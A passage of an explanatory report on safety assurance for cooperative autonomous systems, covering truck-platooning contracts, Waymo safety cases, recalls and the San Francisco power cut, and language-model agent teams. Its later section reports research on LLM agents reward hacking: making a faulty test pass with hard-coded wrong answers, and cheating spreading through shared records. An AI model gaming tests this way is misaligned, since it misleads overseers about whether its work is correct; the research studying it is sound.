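| Wheel-speed and engine-speed measurements both work | Reported speed is within 2 km/h | Platooning with a small gap |
| Only the engine-speed measurement works | Reported speed is within 4 km/h | Platooning with a larger gap |
| No reliable measurement | None | No platooning |

To offer either kind of platooning, the follower must also know its own speed reliably and receive messages within 300 milliseconds. Combining the contracts removes the leader's speed guarantee from the conditions, because the leader provides what the follower requires. The remaining conditions concern the sensors and the radio link.

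Reich and colleagues calculate the minimum safe gap by subtracting the leader's braking distance from the follower's stopping distance:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2c).

Here v and u are the speeds of the follower and leader, ρ is the follower's reaction time, and a is its maximum acceleration before it reacts. The follower can brake at b or harder, and the leader brakes no harder than c.

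As an invented example, suppose both trucks report 80 km/h, ρ is 0.3 seconds, a is 1 metre per second squared, b is 6 and c is 7. The leader could really be travelling at 78 km/h and would then stop in a shorter distance, so the safe gap is 15.5 metres. If the leader's wheel-speed sensors fail, its real speed could be as low as 76 km/h, and the safe gap rises to 17.1 metres.

The certificate changes immediately, but the trucks are still 15.5 metres apart. If the follower brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it will be slow enough for that gap after about 0.4 seconds. The safety case has to cover this interval and any delay in detecting the fault. Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, an introduction to these certificates, describes software in which a monitor takes a majority vote over recent sensor readings. This prevents one bad reading from cancelling a guarantee, but it also delays the withdrawal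 of a guarantee that no longer holds.

The leader's message withdrawing its guarantee could also get lost, so the follower must treat silence as a withdrawal. The 300-millisecond limit ensures this. The drones in the collision tests instead flew on when they received nothing. *Provably Correct Safety Protocol for Cooperative Platooning* (Mair and Althoff, 2023) presents a protocol that prevents collisions even if communication fails. The vehicles agree on a braking limit, and the protocol also keeps them safe before they agree and while they revise the limit after the platoon's members change.

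### Guarantees that depend on each other

Contracts can go wrong when each machine's guarantee depends on the other's. Suppose each of the two hospital robots guarantees to stay below half a metre per second as long as the other does. If both drive at one metre per second, neither has broken its contract, because each robot's assumption about the other is false. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) note that such mutual dependence is a known source of invalid proofs.

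In *Conjoining Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport solve the problem by requiring each guarantee to hold for at least one step longer than its assumption. Both robots must then start slowly, because neither assumption has failed yet. If both have been slow up to a given step, both must also be slow at the next, so by induction they stay slow for ever.

The same argument does not work for liveness. Suppose each robot promises to reverse eventually, provided that the other eventually does. Both can wait forever without breaking this promise at any step, which recreates the blocked corridor. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) gives a method for constructing contracts in which liveness goals can depend on one another but never in a circle. A designer could require the hospital robot with the lower serial number to reverse unconditionally.

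Fraunhofer IESE's tool applies a stricter rule. It adds machines to a group one at a time and rejects any machine with a demand that the existing members cannot meet. Two machines that each need the other's guarantee therefore cannot join, even if a step-by-step argument would show that they are safe together. This is a reasonable precaution, but designers must then find a useful guarantee that at least one machine can give unconditionally.

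### Combinations nobody considered

Conditional certificates can respond only to conditions that engineers have anticipated. *DEIS* (2021), which describes a European project on digital dependability identities, calls these conditions "known unknowns". Kabir and Papadopoulos argue in *Computational Intelligence for Safety Assurance of Cooperative Systems of Systems* that contracts prepared for foreseeable situations are not enough when the possible configurations are unlimited.

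One proposal is to give each machine a reasoning program that shares information with the others. It was demonstrated on a production cell in which three robots drill a hole, insert a screw and tighten it. Each robot can do any of the three jobs if its tools work, but one robot cannot do them all in time. If the first robot's drill breaks, that robot can swap jobs with the third. The program determines whether the cell can continue, should reassign the jobs or must stop.

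The example is too small to show that the approach can handle unforeseen configurations. Each robot has three tools, each of which either works or does not, which gives 512 combinations for the cell. With the jobs assigned in the usual order, the cell can continue in 64 of them, needs to reassign the jobs in 183 and must stop in 265. Engineers could list all 512 in advance. The example also treats failure to process a workpiece as a safety violation, although a stopped production line is usually a loss of liveness.

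### Software agents as testers and monitors

People still choose most of the tests in the methods above. *DURA-CPS* (Srinivasan, Patapati and colleagues, 2025) assigns parts of the testing to software agents that work in a loop. One agent is the system under test. Others check safety, assess security, inject faults, measure performance and plan recovery. A controller runs them in sequence and decides whether to carry out the proposed action.

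The case study used a language model to choose a simulated car's manoeuvres at a junction without traffic lights. Srinivasan and colleagues chose a planner that was relatively weak at this task so that the tests would expose failures. Most of the other agents followed simple rules. The safety monitor predicted whether the car would come too close to something, and the recovery planner responded to its warnings with emergency braking.

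| Scenario (15 runs each) | Runs with a safety warning | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | 1 | 0 |
| Heavier traffic | 3 | 1 |
| Vehicles approaching from several directions | 5 | 2 |
| False obstacle added to the sensor data | 13 | 1 |
| False trajectory for a real vehicle | 9 | 3 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 4 | 1 |
| Total (90 runs) | 35 (38.9%) | 8 (8.9%) |

The planner braked for the false obstacle even though the camera images contradicted it. In three of the 15 runs with a false trajectory, the planner waited for a safe gap until the simulation timed out. The fault injector therefore exposed collisions and also liveness failures, which a test that counted only crashes would have missed.

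The results do not show how much the framework improved safety. Srinivasan and colleagues manually inspected near misses and credit the emergency braking with preventing some collisions, but they ran no comparison without it. The monitor and the recovery planner also used the same geometric checks, so an error in those checks could disable both. Even in light traffic, where there were no collisions in 15 runs, the collision rate could be as high as 18% at 95% confidence.

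The agents did not complete a full loop of analysis, design and testing either. They could override an action during a run, but Srinivasan and colleagues do not report redesigning the planner, repeating the tests on an improved version or updating a safety case. The simulation also paused at every 0.1-second step until the language model responded, whereas real traffic would keep moving.

### Whether automatic updates can preserve a weak argument

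An automated tool may keep a safety case current without making it more convincing. PRISM2GSN would reproduce the mistaken formula for Caution mode every time somebody saved the file. If the team had forgotten a hazard, the regenerated argument would omit it too. A recent date and a complete set of results could make reviewers less likely to question the argument's structure.

Automatic thresholds can have a similar effect. Under the rule that Denney and colleagues presented in 2023, each breach adds the new failures to the record, and the next threshold is based on the new average. The taxiing safeguard started with eight failures in 32 tests. If four disengagements then failed in every ten operations, the record after seven such periods would show 36 failures in 102. The expected number in ten would be 3.5, which rounds to four, so four failures would no longer count as a breach, even though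 the original rate was 2.5 in ten.

The method guards against this by keeping the target for overall risk fixed. The extra failures still raise the calculated risk of leaving the runway, and the organisation must stop operating if that risk exceeds the target. Denney and Pai also require the metric to keep counting violations of the original requirement after operators have relaxed it. They recommend tracking the ratio of current to approved risk over time, which would reveal a steady rise before the risk reached the limit.

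This handles gradual drift well but not a missing hazard, which would also be missing from the risk calculation. The inspection robot's tool has no comparable fixed limit unless engineers write one into the properties. Updating everything by hand is not clearly safer either. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a review that found manual maintenance of safety cases costly and prone to error. They suggest automating updates to low-impact claims and keeping people involved where the stakes are high. Reviewers would also need to re-examine the hazards and formulas periodically, even when every automatic check has passed.

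Neither Abeywickrama and colleagues nor Srinivasan and colleagues measured whether their methods find faults earlier or cost less than doing the safety work in sequence. The work on taxiing aircraft and truck platoons did not measure this either. The study of 171 software projects by Menzies and colleagues cannot answer this question because all the projects used the same development method. Researchers could test it directly by giving several teams the same robot, planted faults and changes to requirements, then assigning half the teams to work concurrently and half in sequence. They would need to record both the faults each team missed and the hours it spent, since a team could save time by checking less.

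## Robotaxi fleets and failures that involve many cars

Thousands of autonomous agents already work in public as driverless taxis. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had 4,488 of them in November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Each car drives itself, but the cars share a dispatch system, remote assistants and largely the same software, so the fleet is not a swarm. A fault in any of these shared parts can stop or mislead many cars at once.

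### Building and revising the safety case

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, defines a safety case in almost the same words as the UK Ministry of Defence. The standard specifies what the argument must cover and leaves the design and the pass criteria to the developer. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains how Waymo applies it. The main claim is that the service poses no unreasonable risk, which is weaker than claiming no risk.

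Waymo divides hazards into three groups. Architectural hazards, such as a blind spot between sensors, come from the vehicle's design. Behavioural hazards, such as passing too close to other road users, come from how the car drives. Operational hazards, such as a malicious person getting into a car, come from running the service. The company chooses safety performance indicators for each group and sets targets for them.

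The case covers the whole taxi service because, as Favarò and colleagues write, "a thorough assessment can only happen at the service level". It includes dispatching, roadside help and the remote assistants, who can give a car information or directions but do not drive it.

Waymo revises the case in a cycle. Engineers develop a release and collect evidence about it, the company decides whether to deploy it, and the company then monitors it on the road to check whether the predictions were right. Ullrich and colleagues describe this cycle as effectively integrating development and analysis.

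*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve criteria for deciding whether to deploy a release. The criteria include the predicted collision rate, compliance with traffic law, and "impeded progress", which covers cars that stop improperly, drive too slowly or become stranded. A specialist reports on each criterion, a committee of senior staff makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. The board can also cap the fleet's total mileage, divide the mileage among cities and introduce the release gradually.

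The people who write Waymo's safety case are independent of those who run the tests, but work for the same company. The 2025 paper also leaves out the numerical targets, so outsiders can judge whether the process is sensible but not whether the targets are strict enough.

### What an assessor does at each iteration

Wagner (2026) writes in *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* that developers have put considerable effort into building safety cases, but systematic ways to evaluate them are less developed. Wagner's three-stage method includes tracing a developer's argument to safety cases that experts have reviewed, such as the Open Autonomy Safety Case, and rating the quality of the evidence. Wagner applied the method to several developers' safety cases during development so that the developers could fill gaps early.

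Waymo's internal assessment examines similar issues. It checks whether each criterion is reasonable, whether the criteria together support the main claim, how rigorous the evidence is, and how much of the relevant range of situations the evidence covers.

In an invented example, a developer claims that a car which asks for remote help gets an answer before it obstructs traffic. Three iterations might go as follows:

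1. The assessor compares the argument with a reviewed one and finds that it considers requests from one car at a time. The developer adds a claim about many simultaneous requests.
2. The assessor examines the evidence for the new claim. The response times come from ordinary days with 400 cars, but the company plans to run 800. The developer arranges a drill at the larger size.
3. The assessor checks that the drill used the software and staffing levels that will enter service, then re-examines older claims that the changes affect.

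Tracing an argument to a reviewed case is a quick way to find omissions, but it cannot reveal a hazard that the reviewed case also omits.

### The crash figures

Waymo regularly updates a public comparison of its crash rates with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Over that distance, they had about 182 injury crashes, compared with the 1,023 expected at the human rate. Crashes with serious or fatal injuries were 95% less frequent.

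The Waymo figure includes injury crashes regardless of fault and comes from reports that companies must file with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The human figure comes from police records in the same cities. Waymo adjusts it upwards because an estimated 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to the police, and weights it towards the areas where its cars drive most. The conclusion does not depend on the adjustment for unreported crashes, since without it the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%.

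The percentage reductions for individual cities depend heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo's rate ranges only from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, which also has the largest reduction, 90%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by insurers, separately compared police-reportable crashes over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. But the reduction in San Francisco was 35%, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), and Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate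 in Austin was higher than that of human drivers. The two analyses cover different years and kinds of crash. Together they are good evidence that the cars crash less than human drivers overall, but weaker evidence about the size of the difference in any one city.

### What a rate per mile leaves out

Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, so the 82% figure is not evidence that the cars are safer on freeways. The comparison also counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car. This matches the way police records count vehicles, but it leaves out incidents where a robotaxi blocks an ambulance or makes two other drivers swerve into each other. A car that stands at a junction for an hour adds no miles and usually no crashes to the data.

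A crash rate also doesn't show when the crashes happen. If a fleet has 50 crashes in a year, the rate is the same whether they happen about once a week or all in one afternoon, but 50 in one afternoon might overwhelm the city's ambulances. Waymo treats crashes as independent events when it calculates its margins of error. This is reasonable for ordinary collisions, but not for crashes caused by a fault that affects every car at once.

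A fleet's experience of city-wide emergencies should also be measured by how many it has been through, not by miles driven. A fleet may drive 271 million miles and go through only a few large power cuts. Even if it handled ten of them perfectly, its chance of failing in the next could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

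Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes a car also sends a request for a remote assistant to confirm that its choice is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited for answers in streets that were already congested. Waymo acknowledged that these delays added to the congestion.

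City officials were asking residents to stay off the streets, so Waymo suspended the service. It instructed the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in groups. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Waymo had resumed normal service by Sunday evening.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when the fleet was small and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. It began sending the whole fleet an update that tells cars about regional outages, so they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for police and fire crews. It did not publish how many requests there were, how many assistants were on duty or how long the delays were.

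Stopping to ask is cautious for a single car, but it became hazardous when many cars did it at the same time and relied on the same staff.

### When requests arrive faster than answers

The following numbers are invented. A fleet has 800 cars, and during a power cut each moving car reaches a dark signal every four minutes. Each car asks for confirmation at one signal in ten, so the fleet at first sends 20 requests a minute. Twelve assistants, each taking one minute per request, can answer 12 a minute.

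The backlog grows by eight requests a minute at first. It then grows more slowly, because a waiting car does not reach any more signals. After half an hour, about 170 cars are waiting, and a new request takes about 14 minutes to reach the front. If N is the number of cars, q the number of requests per moving car per minute, and s the number of answers per minute, the queue stops growing when the number of waiting cars, W, satisfies

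(N − W)q = s, so W = N − s/q.

Here q is 0.025, so W is 800 − 480 = 320. Two-fifths of the fleet would be stopped in the street, each car for about 27 minutes at a time.

| Cars | Share of dark signals at which a car asks | Requests per minute at first | Cars waiting once the queue stops growing | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10% | 10 | Few | Short |
| 800 | 10% | 20 | 320 | 27 minutes |
| 800 | 5% | 10 | Few | Short |
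| 1,600 | 5% | 20 | 640 | 53 minutes |

With 400 cars, there is no backlog. Doubling the fleet without adding staff creates one, even though each car behaves as before. Halving the share of signals at which cars ask for help, the kind of repair Waymo described, removes the backlog, but it returns if the fleet doubles again. A safety case that relies on remote help should therefore state the largest fleet and the smallest staff for which its evidence holds.

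Conditions on real streets would probably be worse than this calculation suggests, because it ignores cars that block each other. Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis in images of the power cut were blocking others. Staff may have to free certain cars first. If they answer requests in order of arrival, they may give a car permission to proceed while another Waymo is blocking it.

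Waymo's criterion for impeded progress already covers strandings and delays to other vehicles, and its benchmarks depend on the size of the deployment. But Favarò and colleagues' example of a target rate is the duration of such stops relative to the amount of driving, and a power cut could barely change this average. Suppose that the 320 cars in the invented fleet stay blocked for five hours, and that each of the fleet's 800 cars normally drives ten hours a day. Over a year, the power cut adds only two seconds of stopping per hour of driving. The case would therefore also need a limit on how many cars may be stuck at the same time.

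### Closed freeway lanes

In the spring of 2026, several Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, 2026). Waymo restricted its freeway service in May and recalled the software in 3,871 cars in June. According to Quartz (2026), the cars had either failed to detect the closure signs or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June so that cars would avoid closed zones and recognise when they were in one.

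The repair did not solve the problem. Rivers reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Around the same time, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department calls the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026). The restriction will stay until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. It is continuing freeway tests with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026).

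Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering all 4,488 cars:

| Recall | Problem | Status on 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed freeway lanes | A car may enter a closed lane and keep driving in it | No permanent repair yet; the cars stay off freeways |
| Manual traffic control | A car may fail to stay stopped when a police officer directs traffic | Waymo completed the software update on 6 November |

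The second recall followed a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer.

### One version of the software in every car

Three of the cars that entered closures in November entered the same one, on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a closure misleads one driver in a thousand. The chance that three drivers who make mistakes independently all enter it is one in a billion, but for three cars that run the same program and see nearly the same scene, the chance may be close to one in a thousand. Human drivers' mistakes are not fully independent, since a badly placed sign can mislead many of them, but human drivers do not all have the same weaknesses.

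This is a common-cause failure, and the recall records show that it can affect more cars as the fleet grows. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo estimated that all 444 recalled systems had the defect. It gave the same estimate for 672 systems in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) and for 1,212 in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). The reports identify the defective equipment by the date of its software. By November 2026, a single recall covered ten times as many cars as in early 2024.

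The shared software also lets the company fix every car after one fails, more quickly than human drivers could all learn from one person's mistake. On 20 April 2026, one empty Waymo encountered an impassable flooded stretch of road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers both generations of the driving system and dates the first operational changes to the same day.

An ineffective repair spreads just as quickly. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether an update from late 2025 had failed to stop Waymo cars from passing stopped school buses. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. The closed-lane incidents after June raise the same concern. A fleet's safety case therefore needs evidence that a repair works, as well as a record that every car received it.

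Introducing a release gradually gives some protection because it exposes faults in individual cars, but it is poor at finding faults that depend on the size of the fleet. Suppose a company first installs the release on 200 cars that each drive ten hours a day. By the 3/r calculation, a fault that appears once in 10,000 hours has a 95% chance of showing up within 15 days. But 200 cars would never overload staff who can serve 400, and a major power cut is unlikely in those 15 days.

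### The company's position and the regulators'

Waymo argues that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and that it restricts the service when it finds a problem. It emphasises that the construction-zone incidents on Highway 101 caused no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The DMV objects to the repeated entries into construction zones themselves.

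The absence of injuries is only weak evidence of safety. Even if the eleven incidents from October and November were independent, the lack of injuries would be compatible with a chance of injury of up to 24% per incident. The three on 9 November were probably not independent, which would raise that limit. The DMV's restriction seems justified, particularly since the June repair had not worked. It is also narrow, because it allows the city service, which has a strong crash record, to keep running.

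The two sides agree that developers should write safety cases. Waymo proposed in 2021 that federal regulation should begin with companies certifying their own. California made a structured safety case part of its permit process in April 2026, as California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes. The new rules also contain several requirements at the level of the fleet:

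- Companies must answer calls from police and fire crews within 30 seconds.
- Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes of receiving the message.
- Companies must report immobilised vehicles, which crash statistics largely miss.
- The DMV can limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which it operates.

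The announcement sets no time limit for answering requests from the cars themselves. In the hypothetical power cut, a company could answer every fire crew within 30 seconds while hundreds of its cars waited for help.

In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that since Waymo mishandled a blackout, regulators should require proof that it can handle an earthquake. This is reasonable in San Francisco, where an earthquake could cut power, block roads and disable mobile networks at the same time.

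### Testing a whole fleet

A company can cheaply test how its support staff would handle a blackout. In a drill, real assistants would answer simulated requests while the organisers increased the number of cars and the area without power until a lasting queue formed. The company would then know, before an emergency, when to suspend the service. The result would depend on how often cars request help in a real blackout, which Waymo can presumably estimate from its records of the 7,000 crossings.

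The drill should also include a failure of the mobile network, since cars that cannot reach an assistant still have to clear the road. In another exercise, testers would order the fleet out of an area while some cars were waiting for an assistant's answer and others were stuck behind them. Testers would measure the largest number of cars stopped in traffic at once and the longest time that any junction stayed blocked, and the safety case would need a limit for each.

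Testers could send several cars, one after another, towards the same closed lane on a test track. If the cars arrive two minutes apart and a warning from the first takes five minutes to reach the rest, two more will enter the lane before the warning arrives. A test with one car would miss these repeated mistakes. After a repair, testers should vary the cones, signs and lighting, because a program that passes the original test may fail in a slightly different scene.

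Some hazards also involve more than one company. Tesla and Zoox, which Amazon owns, are expanding their robotaxi services, and a stopped car from one fleet can block cars from another. Each company might show that its staff could handle a power cut with only its own cars on the road. Testing the fleets together would probably require a city or state regulator to organise a joint exercise, since no company controls the others' cars or can access their request queues.

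## Teams of language-model agents

Robotaxis share software but mostly drive separately. The agents on a software team can be copies of one language model and also build on each other's work, so they can all make the same mistake, or one agent's mistake can spread to the rest.

### How the teams work

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. To turn it into an agent, engineers put it inside a program that runs a loop. The model produces a plan and a request, for example to run a set of tests. The program carries out the request with a software tool and adds the result to the model's next input. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, produced the report for the Australian government.

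Engineers make a team by linking agents through messages or shared files. Often, one agent (the orchestrator) divides a task, delegates the parts to specialist agents and combines the results. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warned in an earlier Gradient Institute report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, that the specialists generally cannot see the whole task, so an orchestrator that divides it badly affects everything they produce. In teams without an orchestrator, the members discuss a problem as equals, or each has a permanent job in a different department.

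In mid-2026, companies still rarely connected their agents deliberately. For the 2026 report, Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and start-ups. These organisations had many agents but seldom linked them on purpose, except in coding, where an agent may start several workers on parts of a task in parallel. The consultation covered only some organisations in a fast-changing market, but it helps to explain why most evidence about agent teams comes from coding and experiments.

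### What changes from robots to language models

An analyst can consider what happens if each of a cloakroom robot's six activities goes wrong, but a language-model agent with command-line access can try almost anything a programmer could type. Reid and colleagues report that many such systems never get beyond experiments because risk assessors will not approve behaviour they cannot characterise. The usual solution is to restrict the agent's actions enough to allow a conventional assessment, which also makes the agent less useful.

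Messages between language-model agents are also harder to check, because they are often written in ordinary sentences. The drones in the collision tests exchanged 14 numbers, and a receiver could reject a message with a missing or impossible value. In a hypothetical example from the 2025 report, an agent that manages a power grid tells another that a substation is "now stable", meaning out of immediate danger but still fragile. The message arrives promptly and without errors, but the second agent, which writes public announcements, takes it to mean the substation is repaired and invites residents to use power normally. The surge in demand causes another blackout.

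Designers can require agents to fill in a form instead. If an agent that books flights receives a form with no departure airport, it can ask for one rather than guess. But a form with the entry "status: stable" would have passed a check for missing entries and still caused the blackout, so designers also have to define what each entry means.

Repeating a test may also give a different result, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Every agent in a team may run on the same model. This creates a risk of common-cause failure, as in robotaxi fleets, and makes the common practice of having one agent check another less reliable.

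### Fourteen ways to fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined 1,642 traces, which are complete records of what a team's agents wrote and did during a task. The traces came from seven frameworks, which are software packages for building such teams. Human experts first drew up a list of failure modes from about 150 traces. When they labelled traces separately, their agreement was 0.88, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A language model then labelled all the traces, and its agreement with the experts was 0.77.

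| Group | Failure modes and their share of all failures |
|---|---|
| System design (44%) | Repeating finished steps (15.7%); not recognising when to stop (12.4%); disobeying the task description (11.8%); losing earlier conversation (2.8%); disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Coordination between agents (32%) | Acting differently from the stated reasoning (13.2%); drifting off the task (7.4%); not asking for clarification (6.8%); restarting the conversation (2.2%); ignoring another agent's input (1.9%); withholding information (0.9%) |
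| Checking the result (24%) | Checking incorrectly (9.1%); checking incompletely or not at all (8.2%); stopping too early (6.2%) |

The two most common design failures, repeating finished steps and not recognising when to stop, are failures of liveness. Together they make up 28% of all failures, so testing only for harmful actions would miss a large share of them. Incorrect checks were slightly more common than missing or incomplete ones, so adding a checker does not by itself solve the problem.

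Cemri and colleagues also changed the design of ChatDev, a framework that organises its agents like a software company. With the same language model, clearer role descriptions raised its success rate on a set of programming tasks from 25.0% to 34.4%. A redesigned workflow with stricter final checks raised it to 40.6%. This is good evidence that a team's organisation matters, although the redesigned team still failed at most of the tasks.

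The percentages are less useful to an engineer today because they come from models that are well out of date. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that teams built on different models had distinct patterns of failure, and that language models acting as judges disagreed about the causes even when given the same material. *MASIF* (2026) later reused 1,048 of the collection's traces, after filtering out those that had no verifiable outcome or could not be reproduced.

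The list of modes is also incomplete. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorted failures developers had reported on GitHub and found that 63% belonged to types with no counterpart among the fourteen modes, though the fourteen modes were more precise about coordination between agents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that three of the modes (repeated steps, lost conversation and restarted conversation) require a shared process, so they do not arise when each agent keeps its own records. These three account for about a fifth of the failures in the table. An analyst can use the fourteen modes as a starting list of hazards, but should not copy the percentages into a safety case.

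### How cheating spreads

Most of those failures look like incompetence, but Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that broke an explicit rule. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and wrote down the design and predictions of each experiment before starting it. The experiments included 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round.

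Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions prohibited agents from writing code just to satisfy particular test inputs, and required them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the problem. A cheating agent made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the test's wrong answer.

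When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16 whose members could read a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

The difference between 94% and 4% probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat. Nobody assigned the cheats in these teams at random. Some problems may be easier to cheat on than others, and a cheat would then appear in the record mostly when an agent was working on one of those. Vaid's later experiments avoided this by planting records and changing one feature at a time. The main results for one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, were:

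| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Empty record, with no statement of how acceptance works | 6% |
| No record, but a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| The statement and a record with no cheats | 44% |
| The statement and a record with one accepted cheat | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
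| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

One accepted cheat raised the rate by 52 percentage points in this model, from 9% to 86% in gpt-4.1, and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

The label "accepted" seems to work as permission, since the same code spread much less when the label changed. Agents also often mentioned the acceptance in their written reasoning. But the code also shows agents how to cheat, which would explain why many copied rejected cheats. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that read it went on to cheat.

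The habit of cheating carried over to a second problem whose record was empty. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting a new conversation for each task might therefore be an easy precaution.

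### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see six neighbours' previous code. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. None of the code carried an "accepted" label. On the first problem, when the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. In the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

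The planted cheater cannot have influenced most of the initial 11% who cheated. Each network had 191 agents that Vaid had not planted, so 11% is about 21 agents, and the cheater had only six neighbours. A separate experiment suggests why the others cheated. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. Team size made almost no difference with an empty record, since none of 155 agents cheated in teams of 7 and two of 159 did in teams of 256.

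None of the 3,055 agents given the second problem cheated. A tester who had tried only that problem might have used the 3/r calculation to claim a cheating rate below 0.1%, but the first problem shows that this would have been badly wrong for other work. The evidence that cheating spreads through large networks therefore comes from a single programming problem, and nobody yet understands why the two problems had such different results.

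Warnings reduced cheating if they came early. When honest agents in the network posted messages about the faulty test, cheating stayed at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without the messages. In smaller teams that received a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the code was unlabelled, but 82% cheated when the record already labelled the cheat as accepted.

In Vaid's experiments, about 80% of the agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but cheating can also start without this help. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group in which cheating spread through a shared library of accepted work. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a different incident and cautions that the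 strength of the spread is unclear, because the agents that found the shared messages had probably already been looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem by planting the records, which makes them better evidence of cause than the incidents, though weaker evidence that cheating spreads in practice.

### Three checkers with the same blind spot

Suppose a team has three checkers and each misses 10% of errors. If they miss errors independently, the chance that all three miss a given error is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If they all miss the same errors, the team misses 10%, the same as a single checker.

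Real checkers are likely to be somewhere in between. Let s be the share of errors that every checker misses, and let each checker independently miss a share q of the remaining errors. Each checker misses 10% of errors overall if s + (1 − s)q = 0.1, and all three miss a share s + (1 − s)q³.

| Errors in the shared blind spot | Errors missed by one checker | Errors missed by all three |
|---|---|---|
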